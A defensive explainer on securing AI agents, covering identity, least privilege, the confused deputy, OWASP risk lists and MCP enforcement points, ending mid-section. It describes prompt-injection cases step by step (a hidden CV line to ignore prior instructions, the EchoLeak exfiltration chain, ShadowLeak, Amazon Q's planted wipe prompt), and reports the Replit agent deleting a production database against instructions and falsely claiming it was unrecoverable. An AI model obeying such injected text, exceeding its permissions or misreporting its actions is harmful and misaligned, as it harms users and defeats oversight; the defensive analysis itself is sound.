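# Security checklists for AI agents: inventory, identity, tool permissions and monitoring

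## Agents, tools, machine credentials and least privilege

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and carries out actions through connected software, with limited human supervision. Besides writing text, it can read a mailbox, query a database or send money. An organisation uses a security checklist for AI agents to verify, before and while it runs them, that it knows which agents it has, that each agent has its own identity and can use only the tools its work requires, and that staff can see and stop what each agent does. Most of these controls are older than language models and come from access control, the branch of computer security concerned with which people and programs may use which data and functions. The checklists of 2026 apply them to programs whose next action nobody can fully predict.

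### One request through two systems

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department types a request to deal with the invoice that arrived from the paper supplier this morning.

An LLM application is software that uses an LLM mainly to produce text. The clerk pastes in the invoice, and the model returns a paragraph that might give the amount and due date and suggest comparing the amount with the purchase order. The application does nothing further. The clerk opens the order database, compares the figures and makes the payment, or notices that the paragraph is wrong and ignores it.

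With an AI agent the same request ends in a payment. The mechanism is a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, sets out step by step. Along with the clerk's request, the software around the model sends a list of tools. A tool is a function, program or service that the agent can call. The model receives a description of each tool and of the inputs it takes, and cannot run any of them. All it can do is output a structured request with the tool's name and the inputs. For the invoice, the loop might run like this:

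1. The model outputs a request to read the supplier's latest email. The surrounding software fetches the email and adds its text to the conversation.
2. The model runs again on the longer conversation and outputs a query for the matching purchase order. The software queries the database and adds the result.
3. The model outputs a payment request with an account number and an amount. The software sends it to the bank.
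4. The model outputs ordinary text reporting the payment, and the loop ends.

A mistake in the LLM application's paragraph does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent that makes the same mistake will have sent the money before the clerk reads anything.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the harness as the software around a model, made up of the loop, tools, context management and guardrails. Every tool call passes through the harness, which can block it, hold it for approval or log it. The model may not follow an instruction in its prompt, such as "never pay more than £5,000", so a limit that has to hold belongs in the harness or further along, in the database or at the bank. The harness can check calls more precisely when they come through dedicated tools. A payment tool gives it separate fields for amount and recipient, and it can test each one, whereas a general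 tool for running typed commands gives it a single string to inspect, whatever the action.

Official definitions also distinguish agents by their ability to act. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, defines agents by their capacity to make decisions and take action with limited human supervision. It excludes standalone LLMs and systems that only retrieve documents to inform an answer. In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom made much the same distinction in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, adding that some agents can create further agents to do part of a task. The distinction is less clear in practice. A chatbot with a single web-search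 tool already runs the agent loop, though it cannot pay anyone. The changes a system's tools can make are a better guide to its danger than whether the product is labelled an agent.

### Accounts, keys and tokens

Before the database or the bank responds to the agent, it has to establish who is acting (authentication) and what that actor may do (authorisation). The evidence of identity is a credential: a secret, a token or a certificate. People usually log in with a password and perhaps a prompt on their phone. A program often has its own account, called a service account, which is one kind of non-human identity. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls any entity that can hold permissions a "principal" and describes it as the unit of accountability in a computer system. This matters for agents because if the invoice agent works through the clerk's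 account, the bank's records show that the clerk made the payment.

An API key is a secret string that a service issues to a developer, for the developer's program to include in every call to the service's programming interface (API). Requests to Anthropic's models, for example, include the key in a header. API keys often remain valid until someone cancels them, and they tend to give access to everything the account can reach, although some services issue restricted keys.

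A bearer token can be narrower. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, describes how a program gets and uses one. The owner of some data approves access, and an authorisation server issues a token with a scope and a lifetime (3,600 seconds in the standard's example). The program then sends the token with each request to the server that holds the data. That server serves the request if the token is valid, without requiring the sender to show that the token was meant for them. By definition, anyone who has the token can use it in every way that any other holder can. A thief who copies the invoice agent's token therefore has the agent's rights until the token expires or someone revokes it.

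Jones and Hardt require encryption whenever a token crosses a network. Encryption in transit doesn't protect a token stored in a file on the agent's own machine, and NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* says that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that can read these files may find credentials that nobody meant to give it, and NIST warns that agents may use them to expand their own access.

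### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about how to keep users of shared computers out of one another's data. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Two of these principles underlie nearly every control in an agent checklist.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. The invoice agent would get one mailbox, read-only access to purchase orders and the right to pay approved suppliers. In current usage, least privilege also means that access should end when the task does.

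Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because they choose their steps as they go, whereas an engineer can read a conventional program's code and work out which files it needs. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An organisation that cannot list every action in advance can still decide the worst one it will allow, for example by capping the amount of a payment.

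Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that stores the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent that receives broad access from its operator at start-up and keeps relying on those stored decisions. When an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Security architects call the component that decides on each request a policy decision point.

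Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles appear in agent security under newer names. Lists of approved tools apply fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Human approval of large payments applies separation of privilege, which requires two keys for one lock. Psychological acceptability means that a protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly and routinely. Without this, NIST warns, users who see too many approval requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of logs because, although a record of a break-in may help the victim, a clever attacker can erase it.

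### The confused deputy

Least privilege and complete mediation both concern whether a program is allowed to take an action. But a program can also take an allowed action on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to take it. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, and one day a user entered the name of the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

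The access check was performed and correctly allowed the write under its rules, so complete mediation would not have saved the file. Stricter least privilege would have helped only partly. If the compiler had held a licence for the statistics file alone, it could not have touched the billing records, but a user could still have named the statistics file and destroyed it. Hardy argued that making the compiler reject certain file names also fails, because some users have a legitimate right to write in SYSX and the list of sensitive files keeps growing.

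Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it to give. Hardy worked for a firm that built a capability-based operating system, so he had a commercial interest in this solution, but his explanation of the problem holds even if capabilities are not the best way to fix it.

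Language models bring the problem back through prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. The model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no internal separation between instructions and data. Developers can prevent SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, by passing user input separately from the command, but LLMs have no equivalent safeguard. Filters, special training and markers around outside text make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but David C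 thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever prevent it completely.

In the recruiter's system, the result is a bad recommendation. A similar line in the supplier's email, with a new account number, would reach an agent that holds payment credentials. The sender, who has no access to the company's bank account, could then use the agent's access, much as Tymshare's user used the compiler's when he typed the name of the billing file. The agent is harder to fix than the compiler. Engineers could rewrite the compiler so that each write specified whose authority it used, but an LLM has to infer whose wishes it is carrying out from text the attacker can add to, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable".

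He advises designers to assume that an attacker may get direct use of every tool the agent has, and to rely on safeguards outside the model. He also recommends a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an LLM processing a party's information should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the invoice agent should not be able to pay anyone once it has read the supplier's email, so the payment has to depend on something the email cannot influence, such as a person or a fixed comparison with the order database.

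An attacker does not always need hidden text. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access across the file system, so it deletes the logs, even though the insider has no right to delete them.

### The procurement agent

The same guidance describes a scenario that combines these weaknesses. An organisation deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and evaluates those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that everybody had considered low-risk.

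The attacker can use that tool to do everything the agent can do. Carefully worded requests let the attacker alter contracts and approve payments that an ordinary user could not, and no alert goes off. The audit logs look normal because each action appears under the identity of a trusted agent, so the organisation is slow to notice.

The scenario is invented, so it doesn't show how often such things happen, but it does show how easy the individual mistakes are to make. Narrower access would have left the attacker with less to inherit, and a check at each payment would have given the organisation a chance to refuse it. The logs are a harder problem because they correctly record which agent acted but omit on whose behalf it was acting.

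### Risk lists, checklists and control catalogues

Organisations that want to avoid this outcome can turn to several kinds of document, whose names people use loosely. One kind, the risk list, names dangers. The best-known example in software security is the Top 10 from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), which groups the main weaknesses of web applications into ten categories. It is useful for training but a poor basis for a test. In *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), the security firm NVISO notes that the categories have grown broader over the years, and half of them now cover more than 30 distinct types of weakness each. NVISO considers it unwise to ask for a penetration test "according to the Top 10".

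OWASP calls the 2021 edition of its Top 10 the "bare minimum" for a peer-review checklist. It instead recommends its Application Security Verification Standard, which it designed for testing.

A control catalogue states requirements that an auditor can assess. The standard American one is NIST's SP 800-53, which covers both how strong a protection is and how much confidence an organisation can have in it. NIST's *SP 800-53 Downloads* page points to two companion volumes, one with procedures for assessing the controls and one with baselines, which are ready-made starting sets of controls.

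For the procurement agent, a risk list might include "agents with excessive privileges". The matching checklist item would have a tester try to make the agent pay a vendor outside the approved list and see whether the payment goes through. A control would require the organisation to restrict each agent's payment rights and review them every quarter, and an auditor could then ask for the review dates and the reviewer's name. Many publications mix risks, checklist items and controls. The six agencies, for example, tell a procurement story that would suit a risk list, but they also advise refusing access to any agent missing from a trusted register, which a tester can check by connecting an unregistered agent.

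## 2023 to 2025: from checklists for language models to a risk list for agents

OWASP's first guidance on language models, a risk list and a checklist, dates from 2023 and early 2024, when far fewer organisations ran agents. The checklist already included an inventory and an item on least privilege, but whether these covered agents depends on what the inventory lists and whose privileges the item limits.

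### The checklist of February 2024

OWASP's *LLM Applications Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist v1.1* (2024) began as a draft that Sandy Dunn wrote in November 2023. The team behind OWASP's LLM risk list released version 1.0 on 19 February 2024, and version 1.1 followed in May. The checklist is written for executives, lawyers and privacy staff as well as security teams, so a good part of it has little to do with security in the narrow sense.

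The *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* (Dunn, 2024) has 13 areas: adversarial risk; threat modelling; AI asset inventory; security and privacy training; business cases; governance; legal; regulatory; using or implementing LLM solutions; testing, evaluation, verification and validation; model cards and risk cards (standard descriptions of a model and its dangers); retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input; and red teaming, in which testers attack the organisation's own system. The legal area has 14 items, while access control is a single item in the area on using or implementing LLMs.

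The inventory has six items. Dunn tells organisations to catalogue their AI services, tools and owners, and tag them in the asset management system. They should also add AI components to the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists everything that goes into a piece of software, and record each data source and how sensitive it is. The other three items are deciding whether deployed systems need penetration tests, setting up an onboarding process for AI products, and having skilled IT staff. "Tools" here means products such as chatbots. Dunn was worried about employees using unapproved ones, a practice the checklist calls "Shadow AI" and describes as the most pressing threat for many organisations apart from deliberate attackers.

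On access control, Dunn tells organisations to implement least privilege and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. The item doesn't specify whose privileges to limit, but nearby items suggest that the concern is access to data. The item before it covers classifying data and managing user permissions, and a governance item restricts models to "data classified for the minimum access level of any user of the system". Under that rule, an accounts assistant that serves both the finance director and a temp may use only what the temp may see. The rule is strict and sensible for a system that answers questions, but it doesn't cover whether the system may pay an invoice.

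For the supply chain, Dunn recommends audits, penetration tests and code reviews of outside providers, at the start and regularly afterwards. These checks and the SBOM suit software whose parts stay the same between releases, but an agent can start using a new tool from an outside server mid-task, long after the last review.

The monitoring item is for organisations to map their workflows to understand automation, logging and auditing, and to confirm that audit records are secure. Dunn doesn't specify what a record should contain. For a chatbot, the prompts and answers would probably be enough to reconstruct an incident. Investigating the invoice agent would also require a record of every tool call, with its inputs, the account used and the person the agent was acting for.

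The 2024 inventory covers products, components and data, while least privilege covers users and the data a model may draw on. Dunn described the document's main subject as "Large Language Model applications and their function in creating generated content". The document mentions software that acts only in a question about securing connections to existing systems and databases and in a remark that LLMs are vulnerable to insecure plugin design. An organisation could still register an agent under the first inventory item, since an agent is an AI service with an owner. But the entry for the procurement agent described earlier would then have been complete without recording that the agent could approve payments.

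### Excessive agency and its three causes

The same team's risk list was ahead of its checklist on this point, with an entry on excessive agency (*LLM08*) in its first version, from 2023. In the 2025 edition, the entry became *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. OWASP defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from an LLM, whatever made the model malfunction. The last part of the definition is useful because a defender can limit the damage without first working out whether the model misread a document or followed an attacker's instructions.

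OWASP names three causes:

- **Excessive functionality** means that the agent's tools can do things the job doesn't require. A developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made extension that can also change and delete them. Or a plugin from an early trial stays available after the developer has switched to a better one.
- **Excessive permissions** are a matter of what other systems let the tool do. An extension that only needs to read a database connects with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. Another fetches one user's files through a privileged account that can open everybody's.
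- **Excessive autonomy** means that nobody confirms an action with serious consequences, as when an extension deletes a user's documents without checking with the user.

OWASP recommends limiting both a tool's functions and its permissions. Removing a tool's delete function narrows what the model can request, but if the database account can still delete records, a flaw in the tool may still allow deletion. OWASP also advises developers to avoid open-ended extensions, such as one that runs any command, and to enforce authorisation in the downstream system instead of relying on the LLM to determine what is allowed. It lists logging and rate limits separately because they reduce damage without preventing it.

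OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. It needs to read messages, but its plugin can also send them. An attacker sends an email containing instructions for the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by using a plugin that only reads mail, requesting a read-only OAuth scope, or making the user press "send" on each message.

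Between the two editions, OWASP added manipulated output to the definition and compromised fellow agents to the possible triggers. Its advice on this one risk out of ten already includes many of the later controls for agents in some form. OWASP recommends running extensions in the context of the particular user, with the minimum privileges necessary, rather than giving the agent its own identity. This prevents the agent from reaching other people's files.

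### Three incidents in 2025

OWASP released a separate risk list for agents in December 2025, which its leaders presented as a response to real events. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites EchoLeak, Amazon Q and Replit among its examples, though calling all three "incidents" obscures the differences between them.

**EchoLeak** was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The security firm Aim Security found it in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, Copilot could read every email and file that the employee using it could open, but it could not send email on its own. An outsider could nevertheless extract company data as follows:

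1. The attacker sends an employee an email worded as an ordinary business request, so that Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets it through. The text calls for confidential project material, and adds that for compliance reasons the answer should not mention this email.
2. The employee later gives Copilot a normal work question. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email together with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions in it.
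3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains the confidential data. Microsoft's software stripped ordinary outside links from answers but missed a variant of the formatting that puts the address on a separate line.
4. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved domains, so the attacker's address goes through a Microsoft Teams preview service on the approved list. The service fetches the attacker's page and thereby delivers the data.

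The employee doesn't click anything and sees at most a broken image. Microsoft fixed the weakness on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production, but only the researchers are known to have done it.

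None of the three fixes that the excessive-agency entry gives for the mailbox assistant would have prevented this leak. Two were already in place, since Copilot had no send function to remove and worked with the employee's own permissions. The third, approval before sending, would not have helped because the leak happened when the program displayed the answer. An organisation checking Copilot's list of tools would not have found this route.

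Reddy and Gujral propose several defences, including marking outside text so that the model treats it as untrusted, access control based on where content comes from, and stricter rules on what the display program may load. Marking is the weakest, because the model may follow the text anyway. Access control by origin is stronger because the system withholds confidential files if an answer draws on an outside email. This is close to the Willison–Bista rule that an LLM should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. However, Copilot could then no longer compare a supplier's email with an internal contract, which is the kind of task people buy it for. Stricter loading rules would interfere less with such tasks, but they block only the outbound routes somebody has thought of.

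A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on a system with more tools. Researchers connected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to Gmail and the web, then sent it an email with hidden instructions to find sensitive messages and visit a URL containing their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a 100% success rate in repeated controlled tests. The agent sent the request from the provider's servers, so a company that monitors its employees' browsers and laptops might not see it.

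Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs as an extension in a programmer's editor. In July 2025 an attacker added a malicious prompt to the extension's public source code, and Amazon shipped it to users in version 1.84. The prompt instructed the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. The assistant could run shell commands, and through them use any cloud credentials on the machine. In its security bulletin, Amazon traced the break-in to a GitHub token with too broad a scope in the extension's build system. Amazon said that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running and that no customer environment changed.

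A token with narrower permissions would have kept the attacker out of the source code, and a review of each change before release might have caught the prompt. If the prompt had run, the damage would have depended on what the assistant could access. An assistant confined to a single project folder, with no access to cloud credentials, cannot delete a company's servers whatever its prompt contains.

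Replit offers an agent that builds and runs applications from instructions in plain English. That same July, the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the application's live production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. It also produced a false message that the data could not be restored. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) attributes the deletion to a maintenance task the agent had made up, and uses the case to illustrate rogue agents.

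The simpler explanation is that the agent had excessive permissions. It was doing development work with write access to live data, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases. This separation protects production data regardless of why the agent issued the command.

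Of the three incidents, only the Replit one destroyed anything, and no attacker was involved. EchoLeak and Amazon Q show that attackers could get instructions into widely used products, but they are weak evidence of how often agents cause losses.

### OWASP's Top 10 for agents

OWASP (2025) released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Katz, who helped lead the work, said in OWASP's announcement (2025) that companies are already exposed to attacks on agents, often without realising they have agents running. OWASP has continued its LLM list alongside the new one, with another edition in 2026.

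These are the ten entries, following the short definitions in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*:

- **ASI01, agent goal hijack:** Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals or plans.
- **ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation:** The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways, for instance by combining them unsafely.
- **ASI03, identity and privilege abuse:** Someone gains unauthorised access through inherited credentials, delegated trust or chains of roles.
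- **ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities:** An attacker compromises an outside agent, tool, plugin, registry or update channel.
- **ASI05, unexpected code execution:** Code that the agent writes or runs gives an attacker control or a way out of a confined environment.
- **ASI06, memory and context poisoning:** An attacker corrupts stored information that the agent will rely on later.
- **ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication:** An attacker forges, intercepts or alters messages that agents fail to verify.
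- **ASI08, cascading failures:** A single fault spreads through connected agents, tools and workflows.
- **ASI09, human–agent trust exploitation:** An attacker exploits people's trust in an agent to obtain unsafe approvals or sensitive information.
- **ASI10, rogue agents:** An agent drifts from its purpose or falls under someone else's control, and does harm beyond its intended scope.

The categories overlap, and one attack can fall under several. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put Amazon Q under tool misuse, for example, although planting a prompt in a product's source code is a supply chain attack. They name an example for six of the entries but not for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, so the list reflects expert judgement as well as incidents. The lack of examples doesn't make those four unimportant, since a company may not be able to tell from its logs that an agent used somebody else's authority.

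### Tool misuse

ASI02 covers cases where the tool is genuine and the agent has permission to call it, but the result is still harmful. *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation*, a 2025 working draft of the entry by Gaurav M and Riggs Goodman III, leaves poisoned or fake tools to ASI04. Its first example, which also appears in the entry on excessive agency, is an email summariser that can also send and delete messages. It also describes an agent that passes unchecked model output to a command line, a research agent that follows malicious links, and a planning agent that runs up a huge bill by repeatedly calling an expensive service.

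A reviewer of the draft asked whether the email example was just a classic permissions problem. The reply was that it is, but that the outcome also depends on how the model uses its permissions when it coordinates many tools. The best support for this is chaining, in which an agent reads records from a database, exports them to a spreadsheet and emails the spreadsheet to an outside address. Each step may be part of the agent's normal work, and only the combination breaks the organisation's policy.

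Sotiropoulos gives a similar example with a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to find and call tools on separate servers. The tool accepts requests in ordinary language, such as one to clean out old items and provide a summary. An attacker's text leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them and then emails the summary and the data outside, using only calls that the rules allow.

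Complete mediation is therefore necessary but may not be enough. A policy decision point that looks at each call on its own will approve all three steps of the spreadsheet leak. To refuse the last one, it needs a record that the attachment came from the customer database. Checking calls separately can also miss bulk extraction. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a commentary from a company that sells monitoring for AI systems, describes a bank's research agent that can extract client data in bulk using its legitimate access. A check on whether the agent may read a client record would pass every time, so a useful rule has to count how many records the agent reads.

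The draft's main remedy is least privilege for tools, such as read-only database queries and a summariser with no send or delete function. Sotiropoulos adds approval for individual actions, confined environments for running tools, and rate limits. Technical methods for enforcing these limits developed quickly over the following year.

The draft's reviewers also had trouble separating ASI02 from ASI03, and one commenter on the page proposed a workable test. If agent A uses a forged token or a false identity to get agent B to issue a refund, the case is identity abuse. If A merely persuades B to issue a refund that B was already allowed to issue, it is tool misuse, with B as the confused deputy. Where both happened, the commenter would count identity as the primary cause. The distinction matters because checking A's identity more strictly fixes the first case but not the second.

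### Identity and privilege abuse

ASI03 concerns agents that act with authority they should not have. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* traces the risk to identity systems designed for human users. An agent with no governed identity of its own works in an "attribution gap", and PointGuard AI, a security vendor, argues that this makes true least privilege impossible. The claim is a little strong, but the reasoning is sound. If five agents share an account, it must have all the permissions that any of them needs, so each agent has more access than its job requires.

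Ken Huang's early draft of the entry (2025) describes how agents get the extra authority. The simplest way is inheritance, where a manager agent with broad rights gives a worker agent a narrow job and passes along all its permissions because this is easier to build. An attacker can then target the worker, which is often less well protected. Credentials can also remain in an agent's memory after a task, and a later user may get the agent to reuse or reveal them. An administrator may also grant extra rights for one job that nobody later withdraws.

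Some systems accept an agent's own statement of its role with no other proof. In Huang's example, an attacker injects an instruction telling the agent to assume the role of billing administrator and process a refund. Such a system will issue the refund even if the attacker has stolen no credentials.

Sotiropoulos illustrates inheritance with a coding assistant that holds a powerful token for GitHub, where a company keeps its source code. When the assistant hands over a task, the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have few rights. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request that makes it publish or delete a private repository. In another of Huang's scenarios, a developer connects a personal AI coding assistant to the company's repositories with one click, granting it broad rights to read and write. Anyone who breaks into the developer's personal account can then reach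 the company's code from a device the company doesn't manage. The company's inventory might not include the assistant.

Keren Katz, reviewing the draft, asked how leaked agent credentials differ from those of any other application. Huang replied that autonomy, tool use and unpredictability amplify the damage. The draft itself includes a more specific difference, which is that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent disclose its own credentials. An ordinary program can leak the keys in its configuration file through a flaw, but an attacker can't obtain them by giving it instructions in ordinary language.

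Huang's main remedy is to give each agent its own identity and issue credentials that cover one task and then expire. For example, a token might allow an agent to read the sales database for five minutes. According to the draft, the drawbacks are that every service has to be able to check such narrow permissions and that tasks may start more slowly. Other measures include signed handovers between agents, explicit approval before an agent gains further rights, and monitoring of changes in privilege. A reviewer recommended logging the time and business reason for each change, since regulators would look for them.

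This advice conflicts somewhat with OWASP's earlier recommendation to run extensions in the user's context. If the invoice agent uses only its own account or only the clerk's, the bank's records omit the other party. A token that names both the agent and the clerk would avoid the choice, if the bank's systems can read it and apply both sets of limits.

### The 2024 checklist beside its agent counterparts

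The table below groups the 2024 items by area and compares them with the controls needed for the agentic risks. "Extended" means the old item still applies but leaves out something an agent needs, and "new" means the 2024 checklist has no equivalent. Several of the new controls have long been used in other parts of computer security.

| 2024 checklist item | Counterpart for agents | Change |
|---|---|---|
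| Adversarial risk: study competitors' AI investment and AI-enhanced attacks | The same | Unchanged |
| Adversarial risk: update incident response plans | Add steps for disabling an agent and revoking its credentials | Extended |
| Threat modelling: secure connections at trust boundaries | Add the boundaries between agents, tools and memory | Extended |
| Inventory: catalogue AI services, tools and owners | Register each agent with its owner, identity, tools and permissions | Extended |
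| Inventory: add AI components to the SBOM | Also track tools and servers that the agent loads while running (ASI04) | Extended |
| Inventory: record data sources and their sensitivity | Include the agent's long-term memory (ASI06) | Extended |
| Inventory: create an onboarding process | Approve the agent's tools and permissions before it starts work | Extended |
| Training: teach staff about AI threats | Add the danger of trusting an agent's recommendations too readily (ASI09) | Extended |
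| Business cases: establish the value of each use | The same | Unchanged |
| Governance: assign responsibility for AI risk | The same | Unchanged |
| Governance: limit models to data that every user may see | Also take account of outsiders whose text the agent reads (ASI01) | Extended |
| Legal and regulatory: review contracts, liability and compliance | The same | Unchanged |
| Using LLMs: implement least-privilege access control | Limit each agent's functions, permissions and length of access (ASI02, ASI03) | Extended |
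| Using LLMs: filter and approve outputs | Check the inputs to tools and approve high-impact actions (ASI02) | Extended |
| Using LLMs: audit and test outside suppliers | Also verify the source and version of each tool (ASI04) | Extended |
| Using LLMs: review logging and secure the audit records | Record tool calls, changes of privilege and the person the agent acts for | Extended |
| Testing and red teaming: test continuously and simulate attacks | Add tests of injected goals, chained tools and spreading faults | Extended |
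| Model cards and risk cards: review and maintain them | The same | Unchanged |
| Retrieval-augmented generation: consult reference material | Protect stored documents against planted content (ASI06) | Extended |
| None | Give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials (ASI03) | New |
| None | Limit the authority that one agent passes to another (ASI03) | New |
| None | Confine the code that an agent writes and runs (ASI05) | New |
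| None | Authenticate messages between agents (ASI07) | New |
| None | Separate agents and limit their rate of action, so that faults don't spread (ASI08) | New |
| None | Watch for behaviour outside the agent's purpose and stop it (ASI10) | New |

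## 2025 to 2026: limiting which tools an agent can use, and how

OWASP advises giving an agent few tools and narrow permissions, but doesn't specify where to enforce these limits or how fine-grained to make them. In 2025, researchers built systems that check each tool call against explicit rules. In 2026, others tested whether those systems withstand a determined attacker and whether an agent can still do useful work under them.

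### One tool call over MCP

Suppose the invoice agent reaches the company's email, order database and bank through three MCP servers. A client inside the harness exchanges messages with them. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of that November defines one message for listing a server's tools and another for calling a tool. A payment goes through roughly these stages, and all but the second offer a place to enforce a limit:

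1. **Listing:** The client requests each server's tools and receives their descriptions. The harness can drop some of them, so that the model never receives them.
2. **Request:** The model outputs a request to pay £1,840 to a particular account. Instructions in the prompt can make a bad request less likely but can't rule it out.
3. **Check in the harness:** The harness compares the tool's name and inputs with its rules. It can refuse the call or hold it for a person.
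4. **Sending:** The client sends the call to the bank's server. An organisation can put a proxy in between, which applies its rules even to agents whose code it can't change.
5. **Authorisation:** The server checks the credential that came with the call and what that credential permits.
6. **Execution:** The bank applies its own limits, such as a list of payees and a maximum amount.
7. **Result:** The server returns a result for the harness to add to the conversation. The harness can first label or remove text that outsiders wrote.

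A limit enforced by the bank still applies if the harness has a bug. But the bank has no record of which emails the agent has just read, so the harness has to enforce any rule that depends on them. An organisation will usually want limits in both places.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. The specification states that a person "should" always be able to deny a call, which in technical standards is weaker than "must". A buyer therefore can't assume that a product supporting the protocol will ask anyone before it pays a supplier.

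### From a list of tools to rules on data

The coarsest limit is a list of the tools an agent may call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want the list to cover versions as well as names, and want someone to verify the approved versions regularly. Attackers publish malicious tools under names close to those of legitimate ones. A server can also change its tools after approval, and MCP includes a notification for such changes. A harness that automatically accepts the new list lets in tools that nobody has reviewed. Models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the agencies recommend a standard description format without sales language. Fixing versions works best for software that the organisation runs itself, because the operator of a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its name or description.

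The next step is to separate reading from writing, for which the agencies suggest distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the accounts department, one agent would open the supplier's emails but be unable to pay, and another would pay without seeing the emails. A free-text summary passed from the first agent to the second would weaken this separation, because it could contain an attacker's instructions. Passing an invoice number and an amount in fixed fields leaves much less room for such instructions.

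Restricting a tool's arguments gives even finer control. For example, a rule can allow email only to approved domains rather than allowing or forbidding it altogether. The rule has to check every recipient, including anyone copied, and read the domain correctly, because an address ending in "ourcompany.com.example.net" contains the company's name but belongs to someone else.

Even a precise rule can go out of date during a task. For example, an agent that reads an outsider's email may need to lose its permission to make payments. Complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked, therefore applies to tool calls too, and the agencies recommend a central policy decision point that checks each request.

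The most fine-grained limits depend on where data came from and where it may go. Suppose an agent tries to pay an account that the rules neither allow nor block. The payment is probably fine if the account number came from the company's supplier register, but it may be fraud if the number came from an email. The tool call is identical in both cases, so rules that check only tool names and arguments can't distinguish them, and the software has to track where each value came from.

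### Dangerous combinations of tools

An organisation that reviews tools one at a time can miss harm that comes from using them together. An agent with 20 tools can form 20 × 19 = 380 ordered chains of two different tools, and 6,840 chains of three. Most are harmless, but there are too many to check by hand.

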